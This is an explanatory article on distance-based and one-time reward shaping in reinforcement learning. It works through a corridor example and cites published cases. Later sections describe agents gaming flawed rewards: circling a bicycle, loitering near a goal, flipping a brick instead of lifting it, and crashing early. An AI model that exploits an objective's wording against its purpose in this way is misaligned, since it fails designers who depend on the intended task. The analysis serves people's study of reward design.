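# Distance-to-goal and one-time reward shaping in reinforcement learning

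## Rewards, returns and the reason for adding extra rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. Most tasks have an obvious reward. *Reward Shaping* (Wiewiora, 2017) gives the examples of a win or loss in a game and profit in finance. These rewards often arrive late and rarely. Reward shaping adds rewards for progress, so that the program gets some guidance before it first succeeds.

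Distance rewards and one-time rewards are among the simplest kinds of extra reward. A distance reward depends on how far the program is from its goal, or on how much nearer the last step brought it. A one-time reward is a bonus or penalty that applies only the first time some event occurs, such as picking up a key or breaking a vase. Both kinds can greatly speed up learning, but they can also make some unintended behaviour earn more reward than the intended one.

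### States, actions and returns

The learning program is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each time step the environment is in some state, such as the position of a robot or the arrangement of pieces on a board. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a next state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number that may be zero or negative. A state has to contain everything about the past that affects what can happen next (researchers call this the Markov property). In chess, for example, the state has to include more than the positions of the pieces, because whether a player may castle depends on whether the king has already moved.

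Many tasks break up into episodes, such as one game or one attempt at a maze. An episode ends when the agent reaches a terminal state. The agent can earn no more reward from that state, and the next episode begins afresh. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state.

The task reward is the reward that defines success, before a designer adds anything to it. The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of an episode's rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor, γ, a number from 0 to 1. An optimal policy achieves the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over any randomness in the environment.

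In symbols, a task is a Markov decision process. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on reward shaping, writes it as M = (S, A, T, γ, R). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. T gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that transition. The value of a policy π, starting from state s, is its expected return:

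V^π(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

Here R₁ is the reward on the first step, R₂ the reward on the second, and so on. An optimal policy maximizes this value from every state.

Shaping replaces R with R′ = R + F, where F(s, a, s′) is the shaping reward. The new process is M′ = (S, A, T, γ, R + F). The states, actions and transition probabilities don't change, so any algorithm that can learn M can also learn M′, as Laud (2004) points out in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. But an ordinary algorithm receives only the sum, so it can't tell how much of the reward comes from the task and how much from shaping.

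### A corridor with a goal at one end

Most of the arithmetic can be done with a small task, a corridor of eleven cells numbered 0 to 10. The agent starts in cell 0 and the goal is cell 10. The actions are left, right and stay, and moving left in cell 0 has no effect. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step gives a reward of 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.95.

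An agent that walks straight to the goal receives the reward of 1 on the tenth step, after nine steps of delay, so its return is 0.95⁹ = 0.630. If it pauses once on the way, the return drops to 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599. If it instead takes one step in the wrong direction, it adds two steps, one out and one back, and the return drops to 0.569. The optimal policy is therefore to move right in every cell. Speed matters here only because of discounting. With γ = 1, an agent that wandered for a thousand steps before reaching the goal would have the same return as one that walked directly to it.

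### Why a sparse reward is hard to learn from

The corridor's task reward is sparse, meaning that it is zero almost everywhere. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, so what it can learn depends on whether it ever reaches the goal by chance.

In the corridor, an agent that picks each of the three actions with equal probability needs 165 steps on average to get from cell 0 to cell 10. If training cuts each episode off after 50 steps, roughly one episode in seven succeeds, which is slow but workable. If the goal is forty steps away and the limit is still 50, the chance that a random episode succeeds falls below one in a trillion. A nearby goal can also be hard to reach. If the goal is ten steps away and there is no time limit, but any action other than right sends the agent back to cell 0, the agent needs ten correct choices in a row. Random behaviour then takes 88,572 steps on average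 to reach the goal.

Until the first success the agent has nothing to learn from. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, shows why. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s, and after each step it adjusts that estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, α is a step size, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. If all the estimates start at zero and every reward so far has been zero, the bracket has been zero at every step and the table has not changed.

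The first success changes only one estimate, the one for moving right in cell 9. If every later episode were a direct walk to the goal, each would make the estimate for moving right nonzero one cell further back, so the estimate in cell 0 would become nonzero only on the tenth success.

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, call this delay the reward horizon. It is roughly the number of decisions an agent must look ahead before the rewards it has seen are enough to identify the best first action. At the start of the corridor, the horizon is ten, because the agent gets no reward in fewer than ten steps. Laud and DeJong analysed a simple algorithm that finds the best first action by trying every policy within the horizon, and the experience it needs grows exponentially with the horizon's length. On this account, shaping helps by shortening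 the horizon. In the corridor there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of ten actions to compare, and an extra reward that identified the best action after one step would reduce that number to three.

The gain can be large. Laud trained a model of a two-legged walking machine for 10,000 episodes, with and without a shaping reward tuned from the machine's early experience. The average distance walked stayed under 8 metres without shaping and passed 10 metres with it. The shaped learner had overtaken the best unshaped policy after 2,000 episodes. In preliminary runs, large shaping rewards had made the learner thrash when they were wrong about an action because of an unlucky outcome, so Laud divided the shaping reward by four to prevent this.

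### From animal training to robots

The word "shaping" comes from animal training. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* traces its first use to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's article "How to Teach Animals". In shaping, the trainer rewards successive approximations to the desired behaviour. A rat may take a long time to press a lever by accident, so the trainer first feeds the rat for turning towards the lever, then only for approaching it, then only for touching it, and finally only for pressing it.

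Reinforcement learning researchers adopted the idea of rewarding progress, but often not the practice of withdrawing those rewards later. Skinner's trainer stops rewarding each rough approximation once the animal has mastered it. Laud and DeJong observe that shaping rewards for machines are often static, meaning that the designer fixes them before training and they stay in force throughout. Much of the trouble with shaping rewards comes from this difference. For example, a rat that kept receiving food for approaching the lever might never have much reason to press it.

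Robot researchers took up shaping in the 1990s. Dorigo and Colombetti used it in 1993 to pass a trainer's suggestions to a small mobile robot, and Randløv and Alstrøm used it in 1998 to teach an agent to ride a bicycle towards a goal. The experiments in *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning* (Mataric, 1994) used rewards closely related to both distance rewards and one-time rewards.

In *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* (Mataric, 1996), four wheeled robots with grippers had to learn to forage, which meant finding pucks and bringing them home. Each robot had to learn which of a few built-in behaviours, such as searching, homing or resting, to use in which condition. Four yes-or-no facts defined the conditions: whether the robot had a puck, whether it was at home, whether another robot was close by, and whether it was night. A table of only sixteen combinations should in theory be easy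 to learn, but the robots could not explore it quickly or evenly because the world around them was noisy and full of other robots.

Mataric's remedy was to reward several goals separately instead of only the final delivery, and to add "progress estimators", functions that gave positive or negative reward according to measurable progress towards a particular goal. Mataric compared this combination with the separate goals alone and with ordinary Q-learning, which gave a reward only when a robot dropped a puck at home. For each method, Mataric measured the share of the correct policy that the robots learned, averaged over twenty trials. Laud and DeJong summarise the outcome as better final performance from the same amount of training.

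These successes did not establish how the extra rewards affected the task. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a form of shaping reward that leaves the optimal policies unchanged in any task. Laud and DeJong replied, in effect, that this was not enough because an agent could still take too long to find an optimal policy, and that earlier work had largely left learning speed unanalysed.

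### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

A shaped agent may do something its designer did not want because the reward was wrong. It can also fail under a good reward, or complete the task but do it badly. The corridor can produce each of these cases with one small addition.

Suppose the designer wants to draw the agent towards the goal and adds a reward of 0.1 for every step that ends in cell 9, next to the goal. An agent that walks to cell 9 and stays there forever gets a return of 0.1 × 0.95⁸ / (1 − 0.95) = 1.33, while one that walks directly to the goal gets 0.70, including the bonus. The shaped reward therefore has a different optimal policy from the task reward, one that never reaches the goal, and a better learning algorithm would only find that policy sooner.

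Suppose instead that the designer gives a penalty of 0.01 for every move left or right, to discourage wasted motion, and none for staying put. Over ten moves the discounted penalties total 0.08, so the direct walk still returns 0.55. Standing still returns 0, so moving right in every cell is still the optimal policy. But before an agent has found the goal, its estimates for left and right fall below zero while its estimate for staying remains at zero. It therefore learns to stand in cell 0, and the less it moves, the less likely it is to find the goal. This failure needs a different fix, which is more exploration or better guidance.

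The remaining case is easier to miss because the agent does reach the goal. Suppose the designer gives a one-time bonus of 0.1 when the agent first stands still, as one might reward a robot for pausing to scan its surroundings. Pausing at the start and then walking returns 0.1 + 0.95¹⁰ = 0.699 under the shaped reward, against 0.630 for walking directly, so the optimal policy is now to pause once and then walk. The agent succeeds in every episode, so counting successes would not reveal the problem, but its return under the task reward alone drops from 0.630 to 0.599. In this example the worse route results from a changed optimal policy, but incomplete learning can also produce one, for instance when an agent finds a roundabout path early and stops looking for a shorter one.

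To help distinguish a faulty reward from faulty learning, the designer can compare the returns of the learned behaviour and the intended behaviour under the shaped reward R′. If the learned behaviour has the higher return, as loitering in cell 9 does, the reward is faulty and further training will not help. If it has the lower return, as standing still does, the agent has failed to learn a better behaviour. The reward could still be faulty in that second case, because a third behaviour might have a higher return than both. The check also requires the designer to specify the intended behaviour, which is trivial in a corridor but may be very hard for a walking robot.

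## How a reward is built from the distance to the goal

A distance reward combines a measure, d(s), with a formula that converts it into reward. The measure assigns every state a number that gets smaller as the agent nears the goal. The five common formulas differ in whether they reward the agent for where it is or for how it has just moved, and in how often they give the reward.

### Five designs

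In the formulas below, s is the state before a step and s′ is the state after it.

The simplest design rewards closeness at every step with F = c − d(s′), where the constant c keeps most rewards positive. *CRoSS* (2026), a suite of simulated robot tasks, uses this with c = 1 for an arm that has to reach a point in space. The reward can also be nonlinear in distance. *AnyPos* (2025), a project on two-armed robots, uses 1 − tanh(d/σ) with σ = 0.08. This gives 1 at the target, 0.24 at a distance of 0.08 and only 0.005 at a distance of 0.24, so the reward provides nearly all its guidance near the target. *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares an exponential formula, w·exp(−αd), with a linear one and with a sparse reward.

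A designer can instead penalize the agent at every step by its distance to the goal, F = −d(s′). This differs from the closeness reward only by the constant c. If every episode has the same length, the constant adds the same amount to every policy's return, so policies rank the same under both designs. If episodes end at the goal, the constant affects how much the agent gains or loses by taking longer to reach it.

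A signed progress reward equals the decrease in distance to the goal, F = d(s) − d(s′), so the agent loses as much by retreating as it gains by approaching. *DD-PPO* (2019) used this to train agents to navigate simulated buildings. The reward was the reduction in the remaining path length, in metres, minus 0.01 per step, so a forward move of 0.25 m along the shortest path gave a reward of 0.24. Without discounting, the progress rewards over an episode add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, whatever route the agent took. With a discount factor γ below 1, gains and losses along the route no longer cancel exactly, and potential-based shaping corrects this by multiplying the new distance by γ.

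One-sided progress, F = max(0, d(s) − d(s′)), rewards moving closer to the goal without penalizing moves away from it. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, used it for a simulated robot arm that had to reach past two pillars, because a good path around a pillar may lead away from the target for a while. But Hao's reward also included a penalty for distance at every step, so detours were still discouraged.

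Some designers compare the new distance with the closest distance so far in the episode, instead of the distance one step earlier. *GLST* (2026) does this to reduce oscillation in a robot that visits a chain of goals. An agent that steps back and then forward again gets no reward for returning to where it was. The total from this term is also limited. *ContactExplorer* (2026), which trains robot hands to move objects, sets the initial closest distance to 0.60 m and gives a reward of 60 per metre of improvement, so this part of the reward can never exceed 36 in an episode. The drawback is that the reward depends on the past. Two agents in the same position can receive different rewards, so the closest distance so far has to be part of the state.

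The remaining design penalizes distance once, at the end of the episode. In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) gave the agent a reward of 1 if it finished at the goal, and otherwise minus the remaining distance. Without discounting, this negative reward equals the sum of the signed progress rewards minus the starting distance. For a given start, the two therefore rank routes in the same order, but the agent gets the information later with the end-of-episode penalty.

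The table shows the reward each design gives in the corridor when the agent is in cell 4. The distance d(s) is the number of cells left to the goal divided by the starting number, 10, so d(s) = 6/10 = 0.6.

| Design | Formula | Forward, to cell 5 | Backward, to cell 3 | Idle, in cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness at every step | 1 − d(s′) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Cost at every step | −d(s′) | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
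| Signed progress | d(s) − d(s′) | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| One-sided progress | max(0, d(s) − d(s′)) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Charge at the end | −d(final state) | 0, or −0.5 if the episode ends here | 0, or −0.7 if it ends here | 0, or −0.6 if it ends here |

Closeness, distance-penalty and signed-progress rewards are all 0.2 higher for a forward step than for a backward one. For idling, closeness gives a positive reward, the distance penalty a negative one and signed progress zero. These differences can determine whether waiting, circling or stopping early becomes the best behaviour.

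### Ways to measure distance

Straight-line (Euclidean) distance in a plane is √((x − x_g)² + (y − y_g)²), where (x, y) is the agent's position and (x_g, y_g) is the goal's. Manhattan distance is |x − x_g| + |y − y_g|. The designer needs only these coordinates to compute either one. On an open grid where the agent can move in four directions, Manhattan distance equals the fewest moves needed to reach the goal.

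Trott and colleagues point out that tasks of this kind already use a distance to determine whether the agent has succeeded, so the designer can reuse that distance as a reward without knowing anything more about the task. They add that a simple measure is often enough to define success. But a measure that works for detecting when the agent has reached the goal can still be a poor guide for getting it there.

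Geodesic distance accounts for walls. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) defines it as the length of the shortest obstacle-free path between two points. Computing it requires a map. Song (2025) notes in *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* that this is needed only during training, because the trained agent no longer uses the reward. A simulator can usually supply the map, but a robot learning in an unfamiliar building may not have one.

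The number of steps left is the measure closest to what the agent has to do. *Learning the Minimum Action Distance* (Steccanella, Evans and colleagues, 2025) defines the minimum action distance from s to s′ as the smallest number of decisions after which the agent has a nonzero probability of being in s′. This distance can differ by direction. In the version of the corridor where any action except right sends the agent back to cell 0, the distance from cell 0 to cell 9 is 9, and the distance from cell 9 to cell 0 is 1. Chance can also make the actual path longer than the minimum. If each move right worked only half the time, the goal would still be at distance 10, but the agent would need 20 steps on average.

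If there are finitely many states and the designer knows which can follow which, a standard shortest-path algorithm computes this distance exactly. Otherwise, the designer can estimate it from the agent's experience. If the agent was in s at step 3 and in s′ at step 10, the distance from s to s′ is at most seven. In *State Representation Learning for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Steccanella and Jonsson (2022) trained a neural network, without rewards or a map, to assign each state a point in space. The training made the distances between points match these step counts as closely as possible, with an extra penalty for distances that exceeded them.

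Steccanella and Jonsson's method needed recordings that covered the state space, and collecting these can bring back the original exploration problem. In one of their tasks, a car has to get out of a valley, and random driving never gets it out. They therefore collected their data from other reinforcement learning algorithms as those algorithms learned the task. *TimeRewarder* (2025) uses expert demonstrations instead. It trains a model to predict how far apart in time two video frames are, without any record of the actions.

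### Success radius, scale and weight

A robot's position varies continuously, so it will almost never land exactly on its target. The designer therefore chooses a success radius, δ, and treats any state with d(s) ≤ δ as a success. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) allowed 5 cm for a robot arm moving a box, and an average of 1 cm for the five fingertips of a robot hand. A smaller radius requires more precision but makes the first success rarer.

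The radius also has to suit the size of the agent's steps. The agents in *DD-PPO* moved 0.25 m at a time and had to stop within 0.2 m of the target. With a radius of 0.1 m, an agent walking straight at the target could step from 0.12 m in front of it to 0.13 m behind it and never be close enough to stop. Because the agent must stop, it can't succeed by accidentally passing through the target area. *Think before Go* (2026), in which agents look for the place shown in a photograph, uses a success reward with a radius of 1 m and adds a second if the agent also faces within 25 degrees of the right direction.

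The scale of the progress rewards matters when episodes start at different distances from the goal. *DD-PPO* measured progress in metres, so a successful episode earned about 20 for progress if it started 20 m away and about 2 if it started 2 m away. The reward for success was at most 2.5 in both cases. Dividing by the starting distance makes the progress rewards add up to about 1 in every successful episode, but the reward then depends on the starting distance, so the state has to include it. The online textbook chapter *Reward Shaping* avoids this by dividing by the largest possible Manhattan distance on the grid, which is the same in every episode.

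The designer also chooses a weight, w, that multiplies the whole distance reward. The effect of a given weight varies greatly between designs. With w = 1, the discounted rewards for a direct walk through the corridor total 0.80 for progress and 4.08 for closeness, while the goal reward contributes 0.63.

A reward term can also be too small, or too similar to another term, to make a difference. Hao gave the distance penalty and the progress reward a weight of 1 each, with a success bonus of 5 and a flat penalty of 0.05 per step. The arm moved about 0.05 m per step at most, so the progress reward could do little more than cancel the flat penalty. When Hao removed the progress reward, the share of attempts that reached the target without a collision barely changed, from 94.3% to 93.7% at the pillar size used in training. The rate was 95.3% with neither the progress reward nor the success bonus,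 so the distance penalty was enough to teach the arm to reach.

The weight can also change during training. In *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, the agents started with a geodesic progress reward because the sparse reward might have been too rare to learn from on its own. Once they had learned that finishing the task earned a large reward, the progress reward could be removed completely, much as Skinner's trainer withdrew the early rewards, and the agents still went to the goal.

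### Why distance rewards can speed up learning

A distance reward can help by shortening the reward horizon, which is how far ahead the agent must look to tell which action is best. With any of the designs that give a reward at every step, an agent in cell 0 of the corridor can try each action once and see that moving right gives the highest reward, so the horizon drops from ten to one. A penalty at the end doesn't shorten the horizon this way, but it does distinguish between failures. An attempt that ends in cell 7 gets a penalty of 0.3 and one that ends in cell 2 gets a penalty of 0.8, while the task reward is 0 for both.

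A short horizon helps even more when actions have random effects. Laud and DeJong give an upper bound of k^(H−1)·|A|^H on the number of policies to compare, where H is the horizon, |A| is the number of actions and k is the largest number of states that one action can lead to. If each action in the corridor had two possible outcomes, the bound would rise from 59,049 to about 30 million. With a horizon of one, it would still be three. Their definition also requires the difference in return between good and bad actions to be large compared with the random variation. If errors in the measured distance are larger than a single step, the agent may need many tries to notice that moving forward is better.

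Laud and DeJong gave their two-legged walker the same kind of shaping reward either after every action or as an average after every five or fifteen actions. The walker first averaged 11 metres after 1,400, 2,700 and 4,500 episodes respectively, and after 7,000 without shaping. Although the reward was not a distance to a goal, the experiment is good evidence that timing matters, because the guidance was otherwise the same. In Song's indoor navigation task, removing the progress reward made the agent fail completely. The small remaining time penalty should in principle have favoured short paths, but the agent's value estimates were too inaccurate for it to work.

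Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, studied a different benefit of good guidance, which is that it lets an agent ignore part of its environment. They analysed sample complexity, the amount of experience an algorithm needs to learn a good policy. They measured this by regret, the total return the agent loses over T episodes compared with an optimal policy.

UCBVI-Shaped modifies UCBVI, an algorithm that adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried. The user supplies a guess, Ṽ(s), at the optimal value V*(s) of each state. The guess may be too low by at most a factor of β, so V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s). UCBVI-Shaped scales the exploration bonus by Ṽ, so that it explores unpromising states less, and caps the estimated value of each state at βṼ(s).

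The cap lets the algorithm rule out actions. Suppose that an action's immediate reward plus the cap on the next state falls short of V*(s) by at least Δ. The algorithm drops that action after a number of tries of order (βṼ_max/Δ)², where Ṽ_max is the largest guess. It then also stops visiting every state that it could reach only through such actions. Leaving out a logarithmic factor, the main term in the bound on regret is

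H·β·Ṽ_max·√(|S_rem|·|A|·T)

Here H is the length of an episode and |S_rem| is the number of remaining states. If the agent starts in the middle of a long corridor and the guess rules out the half without the goal, |S_rem| halves and this term falls by about 29%.

A distance can supply the guess. In the corridor, a state n steps from the goal has an optimal value of 0.95^(n−1). A measure that overstates n by five makes the guess too low by a factor of 1.29, so β must be at least 1.29. A measure that understates n, as straight-line distance often does near walls, makes the guess too high. That satisfies the assumption with β = 1, but it rules out fewer states. (Gupta and colleagues analyse fixed-length episodes without discounting, but the same reasoning applies.)

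In Gupta and colleagues' simulated mazes, UCBVI-Shaped generally had lower regret than UCBVI. It gained most in a double corridor, where the agent started in the middle and half the states were irrelevant, and least in a single corridor, where there was little to rule out. Very large values of β slowed learning. The tests favoured shaping, because the guesses were made by multiplying the true optimal values by random factors. The theorem shows how information about distance can reduce exploration, but it doesn't guarantee that any of the five designs will do so, because UCBVI-Shaped never adds the guess to the reward.

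Distance rewards can also make learning worse. Plappert and colleagues found that DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous movements, usually learned more easily from distance rewards than from sparse ones. But sparse rewards worked better when the researchers added hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt to reach wherever it ended up. They suggested this was because a distance reward gives the agent a more complicated function to estimate and favours the most direct strategy, whereas a robot hand might do better to grasp an object properly before turning it.

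Valieva and Banerjee (2024), in *Quasimetric Value Functions with Dense Rewards*, later combined hindsight replay with a distance reward that improved learning in 4 of 12 tasks and harmed it in none. They used potential-based shaping, with a distance meant to understate the number of steps left, and a different kind of value network. The two results are compatible because whether a distance reward helps depends on its form and on the learning algorithm.

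### The assumption behind every design

All five designs assume that the agent is better placed to finish the task whenever the measured distance shrinks, that is, when d(s′) < d(s). This is always true in the corridor but may not be elsewhere. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) observes that there is rarely a straight path to the goal, so straight-line distance can give the agent an inaccurate signal.

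A map or a learned step count can account for walls, but not for everything that makes one state better than another. *Reward Shaping* describes a small grid in which a cell nearer the goal is worth less than one further away because of a penalty of −1 elsewhere on the grid. Neither distance nor a step count includes this penalty, so both would put the two cells in the wrong order.

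## When distance rewards pay for circling, waiting or stopping early

A distance reward can change the optimal policy even when the distance accurately measures progress, as it does in the corridor, where every step to the right brings the agent closer to success. The agent maximises its return over a whole episode, and many small rewards for approaching the goal, or for being near it, can add up to more than the reward for reaching it. Depending on the formula, the best behaviour may then be to move back and forth, stand still beside the goal, or end the episode as soon as possible.

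### Circling

Suppose the designer uses one-sided progress, with a reward of 0.2 for every step that brings the agent closer to the goal and nothing for a step away. An agent in cell 9 can finish at once and get 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. It can also step back to cell 8, which costs nothing, and forward again to cell 9, which earns 0.2. If it repeats this forever, its return is

0.95 × 0.2 + 0.95³ × 0.2 + 0.95⁵ × 0.2 + … = 0.19 / (1 − 0.95²) = 1.95

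This is more than 1.2, so the optimal policy never enters the goal.

To find how large the bonus can safely be, write b for the bonus and G for the goal reward. Circling beats finishing when γb/(1 − γ²) > G + b, which rearranges to

b > G(1 − γ²)/(γ² + γ − 1)

This holds for γ above 0.618. Below that, the agent discounts the future so heavily that no bonus is large enough to cause circling. In the corridor the threshold is 0.114. One-sided progress gives a bonus of 0.1 per cell when the distance runs from 1 to 0, which is just below the threshold, so doubling its weight would cause circling. The threshold drops to 0.021 at γ = 0.99, so a designer who raised γ to make the agent plan further ahead could cause circling without changing the reward.

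A time limit eventually stops the circling, but it doesn't make the direct route optimal again. With no discounting and a limit of 50 steps, an agent that can observe the time step gets the highest return by walking to cell 9, making twenty round trips and entering the goal on the last step. Its return is 7.0, compared with 3.0 for walking straight to the goal. The agent succeeds in every episode but takes five times as long as it would by the direct route.

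The problem isn't special to corridors. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, prove that a one-sided bonus gives a positive reward on every closed loop along which the measured distance changes at all. By the time the agent is back where it started, the distance has fallen by exactly as much as it has risen. The bonus counts only the falls, so it adds up to half of all the change along the loop. In their grid, where turning round takes two actions, stepping between neighbouring cells takes six actions per loop and is worth about 2.0 with γ = 0.99. Reaching the goal is worth at most 1. (None of their agents learned the task with this bonus.)

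The best-known case is a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) used Sarsa, a learning algorithm closely related to Q-learning, to train an agent to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, and that their reward function rewarded this. They later solved the combined problem of balancing and reaching the goal.

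Klassen's slides illustrate the case with only a few states. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each round trip adds 1 to the total reward. Without discounting, the agent can always increase its total by making another round trip before reaching the goal.

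In the corridor, an agent starting in cell 0 should walk to cell 9 before circling, because walking forward earns the bonus on every step and circling earns it only on every second one. The same applies to a bicycle with a distant goal. If the bonus is proportional to the approach, a full circle of radius 20 m is a ride of about 126 m that earns the bonus for only 40 m, while riding straight at the goal earns it for every metre. Circling near the start was therefore probably not the best policy even under the faulty reward. The reward made circling worthwhile, but the agent was also still learning to balance and had not yet learned to do better.

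Penalizing retreats as well as rewarding progress removes the incentive to circle. If each cell of progress adds 0.2 and each cell of retreat subtracts 0.2, stepping back from cell 9 and forward again gives −0.2 + 0.95 × 0.2 = −0.01, so circling beside the goal slightly lowers the return. Potential-based shaping also removes the incentive, as does rewarding the agent only for getting closer to the goal than it has been before. Rewards for repeatable events, such as touching a ball, have the same weakness as rewarding progress without penalizing retreats.

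### Waiting beside the goal

An agent can collect a closeness reward without moving. Suppose the reward is 0.1 × (1 − d/10) at every step, where d is the number of cells left to the goal. In cell 9 the agent gets 0.09 per step, so staying there forever is worth 0.09/0.05 = 1.8. Finishing is worth only 1, or 1.1 if the agent also gets the closeness reward for its final step, so it does better to stop one step short.

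The reward is highest at the goal, but entering the goal ends the episode, so the goal reward has to make up for everything the agent could have earned by staying outside. If the agent can collect r per step next to the goal, staying there is worth r/(1 − γ), or 20r in the corridor. If the closeness weight is w instead of 0.1, and closeness also counts on the final step, finishing is best only if 1 + w > 18w, so w has to be below 1/17, or about 0.059. At a weight of 1, waiting in cell 9 is worth 18 and finishing is worth 2, even though no single step earns more than reaching the goal.

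One solution is to let the episode continue after the agent reaches the goal. If the agent could stay in cell 10 and collect 0.1 per step, it would have no reason to prefer the 0.09 it gets in cell 9. The agent then learns to stay at the goal, which suits a robot holding an object in place better than one that should move on to its next job.

### The robot that flipped the brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, ran into two related problems when training a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. A reward given only for stacking was too sparse for the arm to learn anything.

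They therefore built a reward that rose in stages. The agent received up to 0.125 per step for bringing its fingers near the brick and 0.25 for having the brick at least 3 cm above the table. While it held the brick, the reward rose from 0.25 to 0.5 as the brick approached its target position. Once the bricks were stacked, the reward was 1. With rewards for reaching and grasping but no smooth distance terms, the agent learned to grasp the brick but not to stack it. It learned to stack from the ordinary starting positions only with the full set of rewards.

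While designing these terms, Popov and colleagues found an agent that flipped the brick over instead of lifting it, because the grasping reward depended on the height of a reference point on the brick and they had chosen the wrong point. DeepMind (2020) used this example to illustrate specification gaming, which means satisfying an objective's literal wording but not its purpose. Its description suggests that the reward increased with the height of the brick's bottom face. Krakovna corrected this in a reply to a reader in *Specification gaming*, explaining that the agent got a fixed reward if the bottom face was above 3 cm, which it could easily achieve by turning the brick upside down.

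Another of their agents held the brick without stacking it. Popov and colleagues explain that letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Unlike the agent waiting in cell 9, this one could keep collecting reward after success, because the episode continued. Suppose 60 steps are left. Holding the brick in the best position earns at most 30. If letting go and completing the stack takes 10 steps without any reward, the remaining 50 steps earn 50. Under the published values, holding on is a local optimum, a behaviour that no small change improves, but the optimal policy is still to stack.

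An agent able to stack would also do better by stacking than by flipping the brick, since a flipped brick would earn 0.25 per step and a stacked one 1. If lifting the brick had been the whole task, flipping would have earned the same reward, probably sooner, and would have been optimal. Popov and colleagues don't give the exact rewards in force when each failure occurred, so the flipped brick is strong evidence that the reward was badly specified, but weaker evidence than its fame suggests that shaping changed the optimal policy.

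With the finished design, the trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starts. Each stage gave more reward per step than the one before, and success kept giving the most until the episode ended. The closeness reward in the corridor lacks this continuing reward for success.

### Ending the episode early

A designer can prevent waiting by penalizing every step the agent spends away from the goal. Suppose the agent loses 0.05 × d at each step, with d again in cells. An agent that stands in cell 0 forever now loses a discounted total of 10, and one that stands in cell 9 forever loses 1. On the direct walk the agent loses 0.45 on its first step, 0.40 on its second and so on down to zero, for a discounted total of 1.97. The goal adds 0.63, so the walk is worth −1.34. No other behavior in the corridor has a higher return, so the optimal policy is unchanged.

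Suppose a pit beside cell 0 ends the episode with a reward of 0. Jumping in is worth 0, which is better than −1.34, so the distance penalty makes the pit the best outcome available from the start. The designer may have seen the pit as a failure that needed no penalty, since an agent that falls in never gets the goal reward.

Whether the pit is worth more than walking to the goal depends on how far the agent has to walk. From cell 4 the walk is worth 0.07, so the agent would do better to walk than to enter a pit there. From cell 3 the walk is worth −0.23, and entering a pit would be better. A designer who tests the reward only on short episodes that start near the goal might therefore see only good behaviour. To make the walk from cell 0 worth more than the pit, the designer can cut the distance penalty to below 0.016 per cell, raise the goal reward above 3.13, or add a penalty of more than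 1.34 for entering the pit.

Adding a large enough constant to every step's reward stops the rewards from being negative, but it also turns the distance penalty into a closeness reward, which again encourages the agent to wait instead of finishing. With the penalty still at 0.05 per cell and the pit still worth 0, the constant has to be above 0.168 for the walk from cell 0 to beat the pit, and below 0.105 for finishing to beat waiting in cell 9. No constant satisfies both, so the designer has to reduce the weight on distance or change the rewards given when the episode ends.

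Hao may have run into a version of this with a simulated arm that reaches past two pillars. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode, and an agent with no penalty for coming close to a pillar ended up colliding every time. Hao regarded this as a failure to learn and let episodes continue after a collision from then on. The bonus of 5 for reaching the target should have made success the best result. But an untrained agent that rarely succeeds can also avoid up to 100 steps of distance penalties by crashing, which would push it toward colliding too.

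### Driving rewards that favour a crash

All of these problems can arise in autonomous driving, because a drive can succeed, fail or never begin. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on training driving agents by reinforcement learning and judged that at least 13 used some form of shaping. Some of the extra rewards depended on distances, such as those to the centre of the lane or to other vehicles, and others encouraged habits like steering straight or not changing lanes.

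For nine of the reward functions, Knox and colleagues could compare an imaginary car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Almost anyone would choose to stay parked, but seven of the nine functions gave the crash a higher return.

A progress reward can easily make crashing score higher than staying still. Suppose the corridor gives 0.1 for each cell of progress, with no discounting, as in Knox and colleagues' calculation. An agent that crashes in cell 5 has received 0.5 for progress, while one that never moves has received 0. If the crash penalty is less than 0.5, crashing gives the higher return. The seven reward functions combined many terms, so progress may not have been the cause in each of them.

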